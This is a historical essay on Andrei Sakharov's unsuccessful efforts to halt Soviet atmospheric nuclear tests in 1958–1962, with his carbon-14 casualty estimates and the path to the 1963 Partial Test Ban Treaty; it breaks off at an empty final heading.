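# Sakharov's failed attempts to stop Soviet nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962, and how much influence scientists have from inside

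## Sakharov's place in the weapons programme and his case against atmospheric tests

Andrei Sakharov (1921–1989), the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told Nikita Khrushchev in July 1961 that the Soviet Union should not resume nuclear testing, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. In September 1962 Sakharov tried for weeks to stop a test that he thought technically useless, but it went ahead.

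People cite these two failures as evidence about how much someone working inside a programme can change its leaders' decisions. Sakharov had more standing than almost any other scientist in his position. They argue that if he could not prevent one redundant explosion in the middle of an arms race, a less decorated insider has little chance. The physicist Frank von Hippel, introducing a 1990 reprint of Sakharov's 1958 paper *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, wrote that Khrushchev's answer ended Sakharov's "faith in going through channels". Researchers at AI companies who have doubts about what they are building now face a similar problem.

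### Who decided what

Khrushchev led both the Communist Party, as First Secretary, and the government, as chairman of the Council of Ministers. He decided whether the country tested nuclear weapons at all. Below him, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name hid its purpose, ran the nuclear weapons programme under Efim Slavsky and ordered particular test explosions.

Two laboratories designed the weapons. Sakharov worked at the older one, in the closed town of Sarov, about 500 kilometres from Moscow. Its official names included KB-11 and Arzamas-16, and the physicists called it the Installation. The second, NII-1011 or Chelyabinsk-70, was founded in 1955. The two competed. According to *Responsibility of the Scientist*, an online exhibition chapter on Sakharov, test results were to decide which laboratory's device the armed forces took. Each laboratory therefore had its own reasons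 to want its device tested.

In November 1955 a test of Sakharov's new bomb killed a soldier and a small girl, both far from the explosion. At the celebration that evening, he proposed a toast, hoping that their devices would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the tests, replied with an obscene joke about an old man at his prayers. Sakharov took this to mean that scientists made the weapon and other people would decide where to point it. He later wrote that he had already known this but now felt it, in a passage quoted in an online biography (*Chapter 3. «The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*).

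### Sakharov's standing

Sakharov joined the hydrogen bomb work in June 1948 as a junior member of a group under the physicist Igor Tamm. Within two months he proposed the "layer cake" design, which the Soviet Union tested on 12 August 1953 with a yield of 400 kilotons. In 1954 he, Yakov Zeldovich and other theorists worked out a two-stage bomb, in which X-rays from a small atomic explosion compress the main charge. The device tested in November 1955 used this design and yielded 1.6 megatons (a megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT). The design had no obvious upper limit on yield. Sakharov disliked the title "father of the hydrogen bomb". In an autobiographical essay in The New York Review of Books, he called it a very inaccurate label for a collective invention, though he claimed authorship or co-authorship of several key ideas.

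The state rewarded Sakharov lavishly. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences at 32 and received the Stalin Prize, a car, a country house and, eventually, three gold medals as Hero of Socialist Labour. He remained in favour after the rebuke of 1961. At a Kremlin banquet in 1962, he sat between Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev and received a hug of thanks in front of the whole Politburo, as Perutz recounts in *Patriotic Work*, a review of Sakharov's Memoirs.

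Sakharov's technical advice could redirect whole industries. His 1953 report fixed the weight of the planned warhead and therefore the dimensions of the R-7 missile, which later put Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin into orbit. Physicists as a group had also won at least one political argument. In December 1952, during an ideological campaign against Einstein's physics, eleven of them wrote to Lavrenty Beria, who then ran the atomic project, that modern physics and atomic technology rested on relativity and quantum theory. Sakharov was the youngest to sign. The purge they feared never came, and the online biography credits the letter. But the physicists were then telling the leadership how to keep getting bombs, and it was harder to persuade the leadership to stop testing them.

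Sakharov held no post from which he could stop tests. He headed a laboratory of theorists at the Installation but, by his own account, had no administrative responsibility. He was not a Party member either. He had turned down an invitation to join in 1948, telling a KGB general that some of the Party's past actions seemed wrong to him, and he was too valuable to the programme to be punished. Because he was not bound by Party discipline, he could object where a member might have had to keep quiet, but he had no vote in any body that decided about tests.

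### The halt of 1958

On 31 March 1958 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did the same. The United States and Britain offered talks, but only after they had finished the tests they had planned. Khrushchev then ordered Soviet testing to resume, over the objections of Sakharov and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, and the explosions began again on 30 September. By November all three countries had completed their series and stopped. This informal moratorium lasted until September 1961. France did not take part and began testing in 1960.

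Sakharov's case against testing began in 1957, when Kurchatov asked him for an article denouncing the American "clean bomb", according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. This was a proposed hydrogen bomb that would draw nearly all its energy from fusion (the joining of light nuclei) and so leave little of the radioactive debris that comes from fission (the splitting of heavy ones). The physicist Edward Teller, the chief American advocate of thermonuclear weapons, had used the prospect of such a bomb to turn President Eisenhower against a test ban, according to von Hippel's *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022). A Soviet colleague, O. I. Leipunskii, had already found in December 1957 that such a bomb would not be clean, because fusion bombs also make radioactive carbon. Sakharov built on this finding and worked out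 what it implied for human health.

Sakharov wrote a technical paper for the Soviet journal *Atomic Energy* and a popular article. Khrushchev personally approved the popular article, which appeared in a magazine for foreign readers that Soviet citizens could not get. In the spring of 1958, an article on the harm done by tests embarrassed Washington without harming Moscow, which had stopped testing. Khrushchev's approval is therefore poor evidence that Sakharov's argument had persuaded him.

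### The carbon-14 calculation

Sakharov calculated that a "clean" fusion bomb releases about as many neutrons per megaton as a fission bomb. A megaton of fission energy uses up 60 kilograms of uranium or plutonium and releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, or one for every 120 million electronvolts. A fusion bomb that burns deuterium and lithium-6 releases one for every 110 million electronvolts.

Nitrogen in the air captures nearly all these neutrons. A nitrogen-14 nucleus that absorbs a neutron and emits a proton becomes carbon-14, which is radioactive and has a half-life that Sakharov took to be 5,570 years. Carbon-14 behaves chemically like any other carbon, so it joins the carbon dioxide in the air, dissolves in the oceans and passes through food into every living body.

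To get the dose he used a shortcut. Cosmic rays have always made carbon-14 in the upper atmosphere, at a rate that physicists had measured, and they had also measured how much of it natural carbon contains: enough for 0.25 decays per second in each gram. Dividing the second figure by the first (taken over the whole surface of the earth) gives the number of decays that one new carbon-14 nucleus will eventually cause in a gram of living carbon, about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. He needed no model of winds or ocean currents, provided the planet's carbon cycle stayed much as it had been. For a megaton the answer is 4.5 million decays per gram of carbon. Carbon makes up 18 per cent of the body by weight in his calculation, and each decay leaves about 0.05 million electronvolts in the tissue. The dose comes to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen, the roentgen being the radiation unit of the day. (His printed inputs actually multiply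 out to nearer 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, a discrepancy that makes little difference here.)

This dose is minute and arrives over thousands of years. It harms people only if radiation has what Sakharov called non-threshold effects, which he assumed occur at any dose and in proportion to it. On that assumption, the damage depends only on the total dose, so a thousandth of a roentgen to each of a billion people does as much damage as one roentgen to each of a million, whichever generations receive it.

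Sakharov assumed that harm rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. His reason was strongest for heredity, since a single ionisation can alter a gene. To estimate the hereditary risk, he took 2 per cent of births as involving hereditary disease and attributed 5 per cent of those cases to natural radiation, which delivers about 10 roentgens over a lifetime. That gives one case per 10,000 people for each roentgen. For cancer, he reasoned that the effects of different cancer-causing chemicals add up and saw no reason for radiation to behave differently. He also cited leukaemia among radiologists, who lived five years less than average. Adding cancer, early ageing and weakened immunity, he put the total at no less than three times the hereditary figure. His separate estimates summed to six cases per 10,000, but he used three in his calculations.

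He assumed a future population of 30 billion, ten or eleven times that of his own day. The rest is multiplication:

- 30 billion people × 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen × 1 in 10,000 gives about 2,200 cases of hereditary disease per megaton.
- Three times that, for all non-threshold effects, gives 6,600 victims per megaton.

Sakharov's estimate is usually summarised as 6,600 deaths over 8,000 years, which is slightly imprecise about both the deaths and the period. His count includes people who fall ill with a hereditary disease and survive it, and he wrote variously of "victims", "cases" and lost lives. Eight thousand years is the average life of a carbon-14 nucleus, and only about 63 per cent of the harm would have occurred by then.

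Sakharov's Memoirs put the toll at 10,000 lives per megaton. The 6,600 in the 1958 paper is lower because it covers only carbon-14, which a perfectly "clean" bomb would still produce. Ordinary tests also scatter strontium, which settles in bone, and caesium, which irradiates people from outside. These give larger doses than carbon-14 but decay within a few decades, so they reach a population of 2.5 billion, compared with 30 billion for carbon-14, and strontium affects only the skeleton. Using Leipunskii's data, Sakharov estimated that they add about half as many victims again, bringing the total to roughly 10,000. On these figures, a clean bomb would reduce the number of victims by only a third.

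Sakharov estimated the combined yield of all tests up to 1958 at 50 megatons. By his calculation, that yield would claim 500,000 victims, 330,000 of them from carbon-14. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single bomb with that yield.

### How the estimate has held up

Sakharov's estimate has held up better than the inputs he used to calculate it. In an appendix to the 1990 reprint, von Hippel compared the carbon-14 calculation with United Nations dose estimates and the US National Academy of Sciences' risk figures.

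| Per megaton, carbon-14 only | Sakharov, 1958 | Von Hippel's figures, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, summed over all time | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen | 5 × 10⁻⁴ rad (nearly the same unit) |
| Future population | 30 billion | 10 billion |
| Serious harm per 10,000 people per unit of dose | 3 | about 20 |
| Victims | 6,600 | about 10,000 |

Sakharov assumed too many people and too little harm to each, and the two errors roughly cancel. That is partly luck.

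Von Hippel repeated the calculation in 2022 for all atmospheric testing up to the last Chinese explosion in 1980, some 440 megatons. Scaling up Sakharov's carbon-14 figure gives about 3 million people seriously affected. Newer dose and risk estimates give between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Most of these cases would be cancers, about half of them fatal at the rates the Academies reported in 2006. Von Hippel also found that the true total by the end of 1957 was about 95 megatons, nearly double Sakharov's figure of 50. At 10,000 victims per megaton, that gives 950,000, close to the one million Sakharov had said he could not exclude.

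Sakharov thought hereditary harm was the firmest part of his argument, but it has turned out to be the weakest. Studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have not demonstrated such harm, and the Academies' estimate of genetic risk is less than half of his, though their cancer estimate is several times higher. He also left out the effect of burning coal and oil, which adds carbon without carbon-14 to the air and so dilutes the carbon-14 the bombs made. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by 30 per cent between 1958 and 2020, and the dose falls in proportion.

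All these totals, Sakharov's and the later ones, rest on the non-threshold assumption. It is the standard working hypothesis for low doses, but nobody can check it by counting the victims of testing, because a few million extra illnesses over thousands of years are too few to detect among all other cases of disease. If even a very small dose were safe, most of the estimated harm would disappear.

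### Teller's reply

Teller could accept the arithmetic and still defend testing. In *Our Nuclear Future*, a book he published with Albert Latter in 1958, he compared the risk to each person with other risks. By his account, testing added about a hundredth of the radiation that people already received from sources such as cosmic rays and medical X-rays. It shortened the average life by about two days, while a pack of cigarettes a day or a sedentary job did a thousand times more damage. He thought that insisting no human life ever be endangered was unrealistic, and less humane than working for a better life for everyone.

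Sakharov's own figures support Teller's view of the size of the individual risk. Von Hippel calculated that the carbon-14 from 50 megatons would at first harm about 40 people a year in the population of 30 billion that Sakharov assumed, or one person in 750 million each year.

The two men drew different conclusions from such a number. When fallout was compared with cosmic rays, Sakharov replied that two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the century's death rate, and nobody thought this made war normal. Others compared fallout with road accidents. He answered that cars raise living standards and that accidents come from individual carelessness, for which the law can hold someone responsible, whereas every explosion is certain to cause harm. Nobody could trace a particular death to a particular test, so the crime would go unpunished, and many of the victims were not yet born and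 could not object.

These are good replies to the claim that tests are harmless, but they are weaker against someone who accepts the harm and thinks the tests are worth it. A leader who believed that testing kept the country safe from nuclear attack could accept every figure in the paper and carry on testing. Sakharov had built the bomb for the sake of the balance of power, and he went on designing weapons after 1958. To change a decision, he would also have to show that the tests were unnecessary or that they made the country less safe. According to the American Institute of Physics, most of his Soviet colleagues also disagreed with him about the harm and thought, like Teller, that the tests were practically safe.

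## Appeals to Khrushchev in 1958 and July 1961

In 1958, Khrushchev ordered nuclear testing to resume only months after announcing a halt. Sakharov found the order politically and morally unacceptable. In a passage quoted at sakharov.space, he wrote that so quick a reversal would destroy all trust in the Soviet Union on testing. He also feared that it would delay a treaty by several years, which by his own fallout estimates could lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths or more.

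### Five proposals and a trip to Yalta

In September 1958 Sakharov drew up a plan for managing without tests. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces it from his Memoirs. He proposed that the Soviet Union should:

1. hold no tests within a year of Khrushchev's announcement, since the Americans and British had said that a year was all they needed;
2. redesign the devices awaiting a test so that the armed forces could, in principle, deploy them untested;
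3. give up the rule that no device could enter service without a test, which he called dogmatic;
4. invest heavily in computers and new methods of calculation, to take the place of some tests;
5. develop experiments that model parts of a device's working without a full explosion.

The last four points answer the objection that a country cannot rely on a bomb it has never exploded. The Center compares the list to "stockpile stewardship", the American programme that has maintained warheads through simulation and laboratory experiments since the United States stopped testing in 1992. So the idea was sound, but in 1958 it depended on tools that the laboratories still had to build.

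Sakharov took the plan to Kurchatov, whom he considered the only person with any chance of influencing Khrushchev and the one official in the ministry who might sympathise. They talked for about an hour on a bench outside Kurchatov's cottage. Kurchatov broadly agreed and offered to fly to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on holiday, if his doctors let him. They had cut his working hours after an illness.

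Kurchatov made the trip, and Khrushchev rejected the proposals. Sakharov never learned the details, but he heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and no longer trusted Kurchatov, who died about a year and a half later. If this hearsay is right, the most influential physicist in the country lost his standing with the leader over one unwelcome appeal, which left Sakharov with nobody to speak for him by 1961.

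Sakharov conceded in the Memoirs that the tests that followed were a great success and technically important. He had therefore been asking Khrushchev to give up something of real military value for a better chance of a treaty. Khrushchev did not have to choose, because he carried out the tests and then got the moratorium as well.

### What Khrushchev had decided by 5 July 1961

Five days before he met the physicists in 1961, Khrushchev received Chen Yi, a deputy premier of China. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961), he told Chen that the Presidium, the Party's highest decision-making body, had already decided to test, probably within two months.

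Khrushchev gave a technical reason: the new design would be one and a half times as powerful for the same weight, or lighter and able to travel thousands of kilometres further. But he linked the decision mainly to Germany. American, British and French troops had occupied West Berlin since the war, although it lay deep inside East Germany. Khrushchev planned to sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year and declare the three countries' occupation rights void. He thought the tests would be a good way to put pressure on the West, and he put the risk of war over Berlin at about five per cent.

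Khrushchev expected protests. He told Chen that pacifists and intellectuals would be shocked, but that it would be stupid to give up a test because pacifists disliked it. He also said he would accept a test ban only as part of general disarmament, because a separate ban would let the West put monitoring posts on Soviet soil and use them for spying. Yet on the same day his government addressed a note to Washington on ending nuclear tests. The Soviet mission submitted the note to the United Nations in a *note verbale* of 7 July 1961, and the United Nations circulated it.

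Khrushchev had some reason to sound tough in front of a Chinese visitor, but he probably did not invent the decision, since he asked Chen to keep it strictly secret and tests resumed on roughly the schedule he gave.

### The note and the dinner speech

On 10 July Khrushchev assembled the nuclear scientists in the Kremlin to tell them that tests would resume, not to discuss it. Sakharov wrote a short note during the meeting and passed it to him.

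Sakharov described the note twice. In his 1974 essay in The New York Review of Books, he recalled warning that new tests would undermine the test-ban and disarmament talks and start another round of the arms race, especially in intercontinental missiles and missile defence. In the Memoirs version, which sakharov.space summarises, he told Khrushchev that ending the moratorium would harm Soviet interests by letting the United States improve its weapons. He ended by asking whether the tests would not do irreparable harm to the negotiations and to peace.

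Much of Sakharov's argument had little chance of persuading Khrushchev, given what Khrushchev had told Chen Yi. Sakharov was defending negotiations that Khrushchev did not want to conclude on the terms available. His point about American weapons was more likely to persuade Khrushchev, because it concerned something Khrushchev cared about.

Khrushchev put the note in his breast pocket and invited everyone to dinner, where he talked about it for half an hour or more. He said the Soviet Union must not hold fewer tests than the United States and had to negotiate from a position of strength, because its opponents understood nothing else. He called Sakharov a good scientist who had strayed into politics, which he should leave to the specialists. The scientists should make their bombs and test them, and the leadership would help. Khrushchev said he would be "a jellyfish" and not the head of a government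 if he listened to people like Sakharov. In the 1974 account, he also said that Soviet policy had helped elect Kennedy in 1960, but that Kennedy was no use to them if his hands were tied.

Sakharov's two accounts differ mostly in tone. In 1974 he remembered the speech for its frankness and thought Khrushchev was voicing more than a personal opinion. In the Memoirs he described Khrushchev turning red and raising his voice. Both accounts come from the same witness, many years later, so their agreement is weak evidence. Khrushchev's conversation with Chen Yi is better evidence, because Sakharov could hardly have seen the record of it, and Khrushchev's reasoning there closely matches what Sakharov attributed to him.

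Khrushchev delivered this rebuke to a closed gathering of officials and scientists, so Sakharov's colleagues heard it but the public did not. He told the diners that the Soviet Union could not openly admit to a policy based on strength. In *Recollections of Various Years*, the physicist A. I. Pavlovsky (1991) quotes Sakharov as saying that he was left on his own and that only one man came up to him to express solidarity. That man was Yuri Zysin, who had led a group of experimenters at the Installation. Pavlovsky had worked in Zysin's group, but his account of this episode relies on Sakharov's memory.

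Sakharov tried both kinds of argument open to him, technical and political. In 1958 he proposed technical substitutes for testing, although by his own account Khrushchev had decided the question on political grounds, without regard to the technical side. In July 1961 he gave political reasons, and Khrushchev told him that politics was not a scientist's business.

### Khrushchev's own account

Khrushchev (1974) tells the story quite differently in *Khrushchev Remembers*, the second volume of memoirs he dictated onto tape in retirement. His account has no note, dinner or anger. Sakharov telephones a day or two before the tests resume and asks him to cancel them because they will harm mankind. Khrushchev replies courteously that he is responsible for the country's security and that cancelling would be a crime against the state. The leadership then discusses Sakharov's petition and decides to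 go ahead.

Khrushchev seems to have combined three episodes. The explosion he describes took place in October 1961. He complains that the Americans "went right on testing" while the Soviet Union held back, which was true for part of 1958, but by the summer of 1961 the United States had not tested for more than two and a half years. Sakharov did telephone him shortly before a test, but that was in September 1962. The foreword to the memoirs warns readers not to expect Khrushchev to be objective about facts, and recommends the book for the state of mind it reveals.

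Khrushchev called Sakharov "a crystal of morality" and was sure that he had the best of motives. He also gave a fair account of the moral case against fallout. But he thought Sakharov went too far in claiming a say over what happened to the bomb once he had built it, and was "somewhat on [his] guard" with him from then on. A clearer explanation of the harm would probably not have changed Khrushchev's mind.

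### The tests resume

Sakharov's prediction about the United States came true within days of the Soviet Union resuming tests at the start of September. Khrushchev then used the American decision to test as a reason to continue. On 7 September he told Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, that Kennedy had just ordered American tests, and asked what else the Soviet Union could now do.

When Nehru pressed Khrushchev on radioactivity, Khrushchev said that he shared the concern, but that a clean atmosphere was no use to a country under attack, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). He compared the Western powers to an executioner who cures a condemned man before cutting off his head. He complained that France had gone on testing while the world stayed calm, and that the Soviet Union had held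 fewer tests than the Western powers. He said that anyone worried about health should work for general disarmament, which would end the tests too. He assured Nehru that the largest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons.

Scientists had supplied part of his case. On 26 July he told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that Soviet scientists had suggested a 100-megaton bomb and said that it required test explosions. McCloy replied that scientists always demanded explosions, as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) has it. (Khrushchev also repeated what he had told Kennedy in June, that the Soviet Union would follow if the Americans tested first. The Presidium had decided otherwise at least three weeks earlier.)

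It is unclear how far Sakharov himself supported the giant bomb. PRoAtom, a Russian nuclear-industry publication, lists him among the bomb's supporters and dates the final decision to July, when the Installation's scientific leaders reported that 100 megatons was possible. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Khrushchev ordered the bomb from Sakharov on 10 July, the day he rebuked him. In his Memoirs, Sakharov dated his work on it to after Khrushchev had rejected his appeal. If PRoAtom is right, Sakharov was arguing against tests while supporting a weapon that would have to be tested. Even if his own account is right, he was one physicist asking Khrushchev to hold back while the Installation was offering the largest bomb in history.

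### The 50-megaton bomb

The Soviet Union exploded that bomb over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October 1961, less than four months after the dinner. Wellerstein (2021), in *An unearthly spectacle*, compares the bomb's size to that of a small school bus. Khrushchev recalled that the designers had calculated a yield of 50 megatons and measured 57.

The full design would have given 100 megatons, about half of it from fission. For the test, the designers replaced fissionable material around at least the final stage with lead, which halved the yield and meant that about 97 per cent of the energy came from fusion. According to sakharov.space, Sakharov decided this to limit the harm to people and the environment. Khrushchev told the Party congress that October that the full 100 megatons might break the country's own windows, so others also had reasons to want a smaller explosion. By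 Sakharov's 1958 figures, even so "clean" a bomb would claim some 330,000 victims, and halving the yield spared at least as many. If the decision was his, he did far more to limit the damage as a designer that autumn than he had by petitioning Khrushchev.

Sakharov seems to have worked on the bomb willingly. Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, who designed it with him, wrote in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994) that it was the last device he worked on intensely and "without hesitation". They thought he wanted to show politicians that nobody could win a nuclear war. When someone asked him why they needed such a "cannibalistic" weapon, he smiled and quoted Khrushchev, who wanted it to hang over the capitalists like the sword of Damocles. The bulletin's editors cite the Memoirs to point out that Sakharov had first objected to the tests, but add that, by his own account,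 he was "going all out" to get the most from the autumn series once Khrushchev had decided.

After the test, Sakharov worried that the bomb had no good means of delivery, since bombers were easy to shoot down. Without being ordered to, he imagined a huge nuclear-powered torpedo that a submarine could fire at a port. He dropped the idea when a rear admiral told him that such mass killing was repugnant to sailors. He recalled feeling ashamed of it in a passage quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*.

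### What carrying on did to his objection

Sakharov still believed in mutual deterrence, so he could oppose a round of tests and still want the Soviet Union to have the best weapons. He also trusted Khrushchev, who had exposed Stalin's crimes, released political prisoners and called for peaceful coexistence with the West. The American Institute of Physics thinks he trusted Khrushchev too much. Sakharov later said he had also stayed at the Installation because his presence there might prove decisive in a crisis.

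Perutz is much harsher, calling the Sakharov of these years a "cold-blooded inventor". He finds no sign that Sakharov ever asked whether it was wise to arm Khrushchev's and Brezhnev's regimes, even after he had come to see what they were like. This criticism has some force, because Sakharov wrote in 1974 that he had noticed cynical people in charge while he was still working on the weapons. A belief in deterrence does not explain why he trusted such people with a bomb that had no clear military use.

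Sakharov's continued work also made his objection easy to ignore. Khrushchev could reject the July 1961 note, humiliate him and still receive the bomb in time for the Party congress. Khrushchev may have been wary of him, but had no practical reason to treat the protest as a problem. On 7 March 1962 a secret decree made Sakharov a Hero of Socialist Labour for the third time, the most the law allowed, for carrying out "a special task of the Government", and Khrushchev pinned on the medal himself.

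Refusing to work might not have given Sakharov more influence. Other designers on the team could probably have finished the bomb. Khrushchev compared Sakharov with the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who refused to do military research. Khrushchev turned down Kapitsa's request for research money because the work had no military urgency, and he refused to let Kapitsa travel abroad because he feared Kapitsa would let slip how few bombs the country had. Sakharov, who kept building bombs, could still reach Khrushchev by telephone in September 1962.

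## The duplicate test of 1962 and the treaty of 1963

Soviet testing grew in 1962. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports 35 atmospheric explosions at the site between August and December, with a combined yield of about 133 megatons, about one and a half times the 1961 total. Sakharov tried to stop one of these tests because he thought it would add nothing to what the designers already knew. Khrushchev had told him in July 1961 to leave politics to the politicians, but a weapons designer was plainly qualified to make this new objection.

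### Two laboratories with the same bomb

The second laboratory had started with a third of the Installation's staff, according to PRoAtom's *TSAR BOMB 50 YEARS*. By the autumn of 1962 the two laboratories, working separately, had designed very similar warheads with the same calculated yield, and tests were to decide between them.

Sakharov wrote in 1974 that the ministry ordered the duplicate test "basically from bureaucratic interests". He did not say what these were, but Slavsky, who was responsible for both laboratories, probably wanted to avoid a dispute between them. If he had chosen between their designs on paper, the losing laboratory could have complained that nobody had tried its bomb. The rule against adopting untested devices, which Sakharov had attacked in 1958, was probably another reason.

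Sakharov's claim that the test was useless is less certain. The second laboratory's device was somewhat heavier than the Installation's, a serious drawback in a missile warhead. The armed forces therefore had a reason to prefer the Installation's device, but under the rule they could not have it until it had been tested. Sakharov may well have been right that the designers would learn almost nothing from the test, but it would give the ministry a lighter warhead. To win on technical grounds, he had to persuade Slavsky that the weight did not matter or that calculations could replace the test, an argument he had already lost in 1958.

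### Which explosions they were

Sakharov gave no dates in 1974. *Chapter 3. «The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* puts the second laboratory's test on 25 September 1962 and the Installation's on 27 September. The list that Khalturin and colleagues compiled has one explosion at Novaya Zemlya on each day:

| Date | Yield | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 1962 | 19.1 megatons | 4,090 metres |
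| 27 September 1962 | over 10 megatons (exact figure unpublished) | 3,900 metres |

These are probably the right pair. Only six of the 85 atmospheric tests at the site reached 10 megatons, and Sakharov remembered the explosion as powerful. But the list does not give the laboratory or the device, and similar yields are weak evidence on their own. Explosions on 15 and 16 September also had similar yields, at 3.1 and 3.25 megatons, so the identification depends on the biography's dates.

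If the two devices performed alike, the duplicate test also yielded about 19 megatons. By Sakharov's estimate of 10,000 victims per megaton, that would mean about 190,000 victims. Even the published minimum yield of 10 megatons would mean 100,000.

### Weeks of lobbying and two telephone calls

Sakharov first argued to Slavsky that the country could cancel one of the tests without weakening its defences, but Slavsky disagreed. Sakharov had come to see atmospheric testing as a crime, like secretly putting germs into a city's water supply. By his own account, his colleagues did not share this view, so few were likely to help him.

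He then went to Evgeny Zababakhin, who directed the second laboratory, and offered to hold back the Installation's device, which would have hurt his own laboratory in the competition. The second laboratory exploded its device on 25 September and got the yield it expected, but the ministry still scheduled the Installation's test. Sakharov was now desperate to stop it. He and Yuly Khariton, the Installation's scientific director, led the design work there, but the ministry ordered the tests, so Sakharov did not control whether the device he had offered to hold back would be exploded.

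On the eve of the duplicate test, Sakharov telephoned Slavsky and threatened to resign. "We're not holding you by the throat," Slavsky replied, as Sakharov recalled in The New York Review of Books. Sakharov then reached Khrushchev by telephone in Ashkhabad, the capital of Soviet Turkmenistan, and begged him to intervene. The next day he spoke to one of Khrushchev's close advisers, but the test had been moved to an earlier hour and the bomber had already carried its load to the target. Sakharov put his face down on his desk and wept.

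Sakharov's 1974 account describes a single useless test and leaves out the rival laboratories and the offer to Zababakhin, perhaps because he was still keeping military secrets. The online biography, which draws on his later Memoirs, includes both but omits the resignation threat and the adviser. In 1974 Sakharov did not say who had changed the hour of the test. According to the biography, Slavsky secretly brought it forward by several hours to stop him from interfering.

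The earlier start could have been routine. Khalturin and colleagues write that a State Commission in Moscow chose the device for each test, and that its head, who was usually at Novaya Zemlya, set the final hour according to the weather. Slavsky may also have had both reasons. If the wind was favorable, he didn't need to invent a pretext.

### Why the threat and the appeal failed

A threat to resign works only if the person receiving it believes it and would lose more from the resignation than from giving in. The less likely the resignation seems, the greater that loss must be for the threat to work.

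All three quantities were against Sakharov. He had protested in 1958 and 1961 and gone back to work both times, so Slavsky had little reason to think he would leave now, and Sakharov did stay on. The ministry could also have managed without him. The bomb he had designed was finished and could be exploded in his absence. For future weapons the ministry had the Installation's other theorists and a second laboratory, so the rivalry that produced the duplicate test also made Sakharov easier to replace. Giving way would have meant delaying or losing the lighter warhead and disappointing the people who had built it. Slavsky's answer is consistent with either doubting that Sakharov would leave or not caring if he did.

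Sakharov would have had more leverage earlier, while the ministry still needed him to finish the design, or if other leading designers had threatened to leave with him. They were unlikely to do that, since most of them saw nothing wrong with the test.

The appeal to Khrushchev had a different weakness, because it required him to take one physicist's word over his minister's, by telephone, and get an order through before the bomb fell. The bombers flew from a base on the Kola Peninsula, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site.

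Khrushchev may also have received the appeal in time and turned it down. If this was the call he misdated to 1961 in his memoirs, he had discussed it with the other leaders and decided to go ahead, so the change of hour made no difference.

If he had not yet decided, the schedule was crucial. A threat to resign or an appeal to a higher authority can work only while the decision can still be reversed, so an official who can hold the test earlier can defeat both without answering either.

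### Sitting on two chairs

Sakharov called this probably the most terrible lesson of his life: "you can't sit on two chairs at once". He had been both a trusted weapons designer and an opponent of atmospheric tests, and he had hoped that his standing as a designer would get his objections heard. They were heard, but they had no effect on the test schedule.

According to the American Institute of Physics, this defeat changed Sakharov more than the rebuke of 1961 because he could no longer assume that the leaders knew something he did not. The redundant test was a technical matter inside his own ministry, and hardly anyone knew more about it than he did, whereas Khrushchev might have understood Berlin or Kennedy better than a physicist could.

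If the lesson was that Sakharov had to choose between working inside the weapons program and opposing its tests, he did not act on it at once. He resolved to devote himself to ending biologically harmful tests but stayed at the Installation.

### A ban without inspectors

The three nuclear powers had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the main obstacle was underground explosions. A country can detect tests in the air, in space or under water from a distance, but a small underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. American scientists said they could not always tell the two apart without inspecting the site, and Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies.

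A friend suggested to Sakharov that the negotiators could simply leave underground tests out. Nearly all the fallout came from explosions in the other three environments, so a partial ban would deal with most of the contamination and avoid the argument about inspection. (Underground tests were not perfectly clean. In 1969 gas escaping from one at Novaya Zemlya exposed more than 80 people to about 40 roentgens each.)

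The friend Sakharov left unnamed in 1974 was Viktor Adamsky, his subordinate and one of the designers of the 50-megaton bomb. Sakharov took the idea to Slavsky, who was staying at a government sanatorium outside Moscow with a deputy foreign minister. Adamsky wrote a memorandum to Khrushchev. His article *Dear Mr. Krushchev* describes how he and his colleagues, worried about the medical effects of fallout, tried to persuade Soviet policy-makers to support a ban on all but underground tests.

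Sakharov dated his visit to Slavsky to 1962, while the online biography dates Adamsky's suggestion to the spring of 1963. The idea was already familiar to diplomats on either date. President Eisenhower had made a similar proposal, as Sakharov acknowledged, and Khrushchev had not taken it up. On 27 August 1962, a month before the duplicate test, the United States and Britain formally proposed a treaty covering exactly these three environments. Adamsky and Sakharov were urging their government to accept what the other side had already offered.

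Khrushchev publicly backed such a ban on 2 July 1963. Two weeks later he received Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, and the British minister Lord Hailsham in the Kremlin. As Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev began by ruling out even the two or three inspections he had once been willing to accept. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. But he was ready to sign a ban in three environments, which needed no inspection. Harriman preferred to ban underground tests as well, but Kennedy had authorised him to settle for less. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

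### Sakharov's share in the treaty

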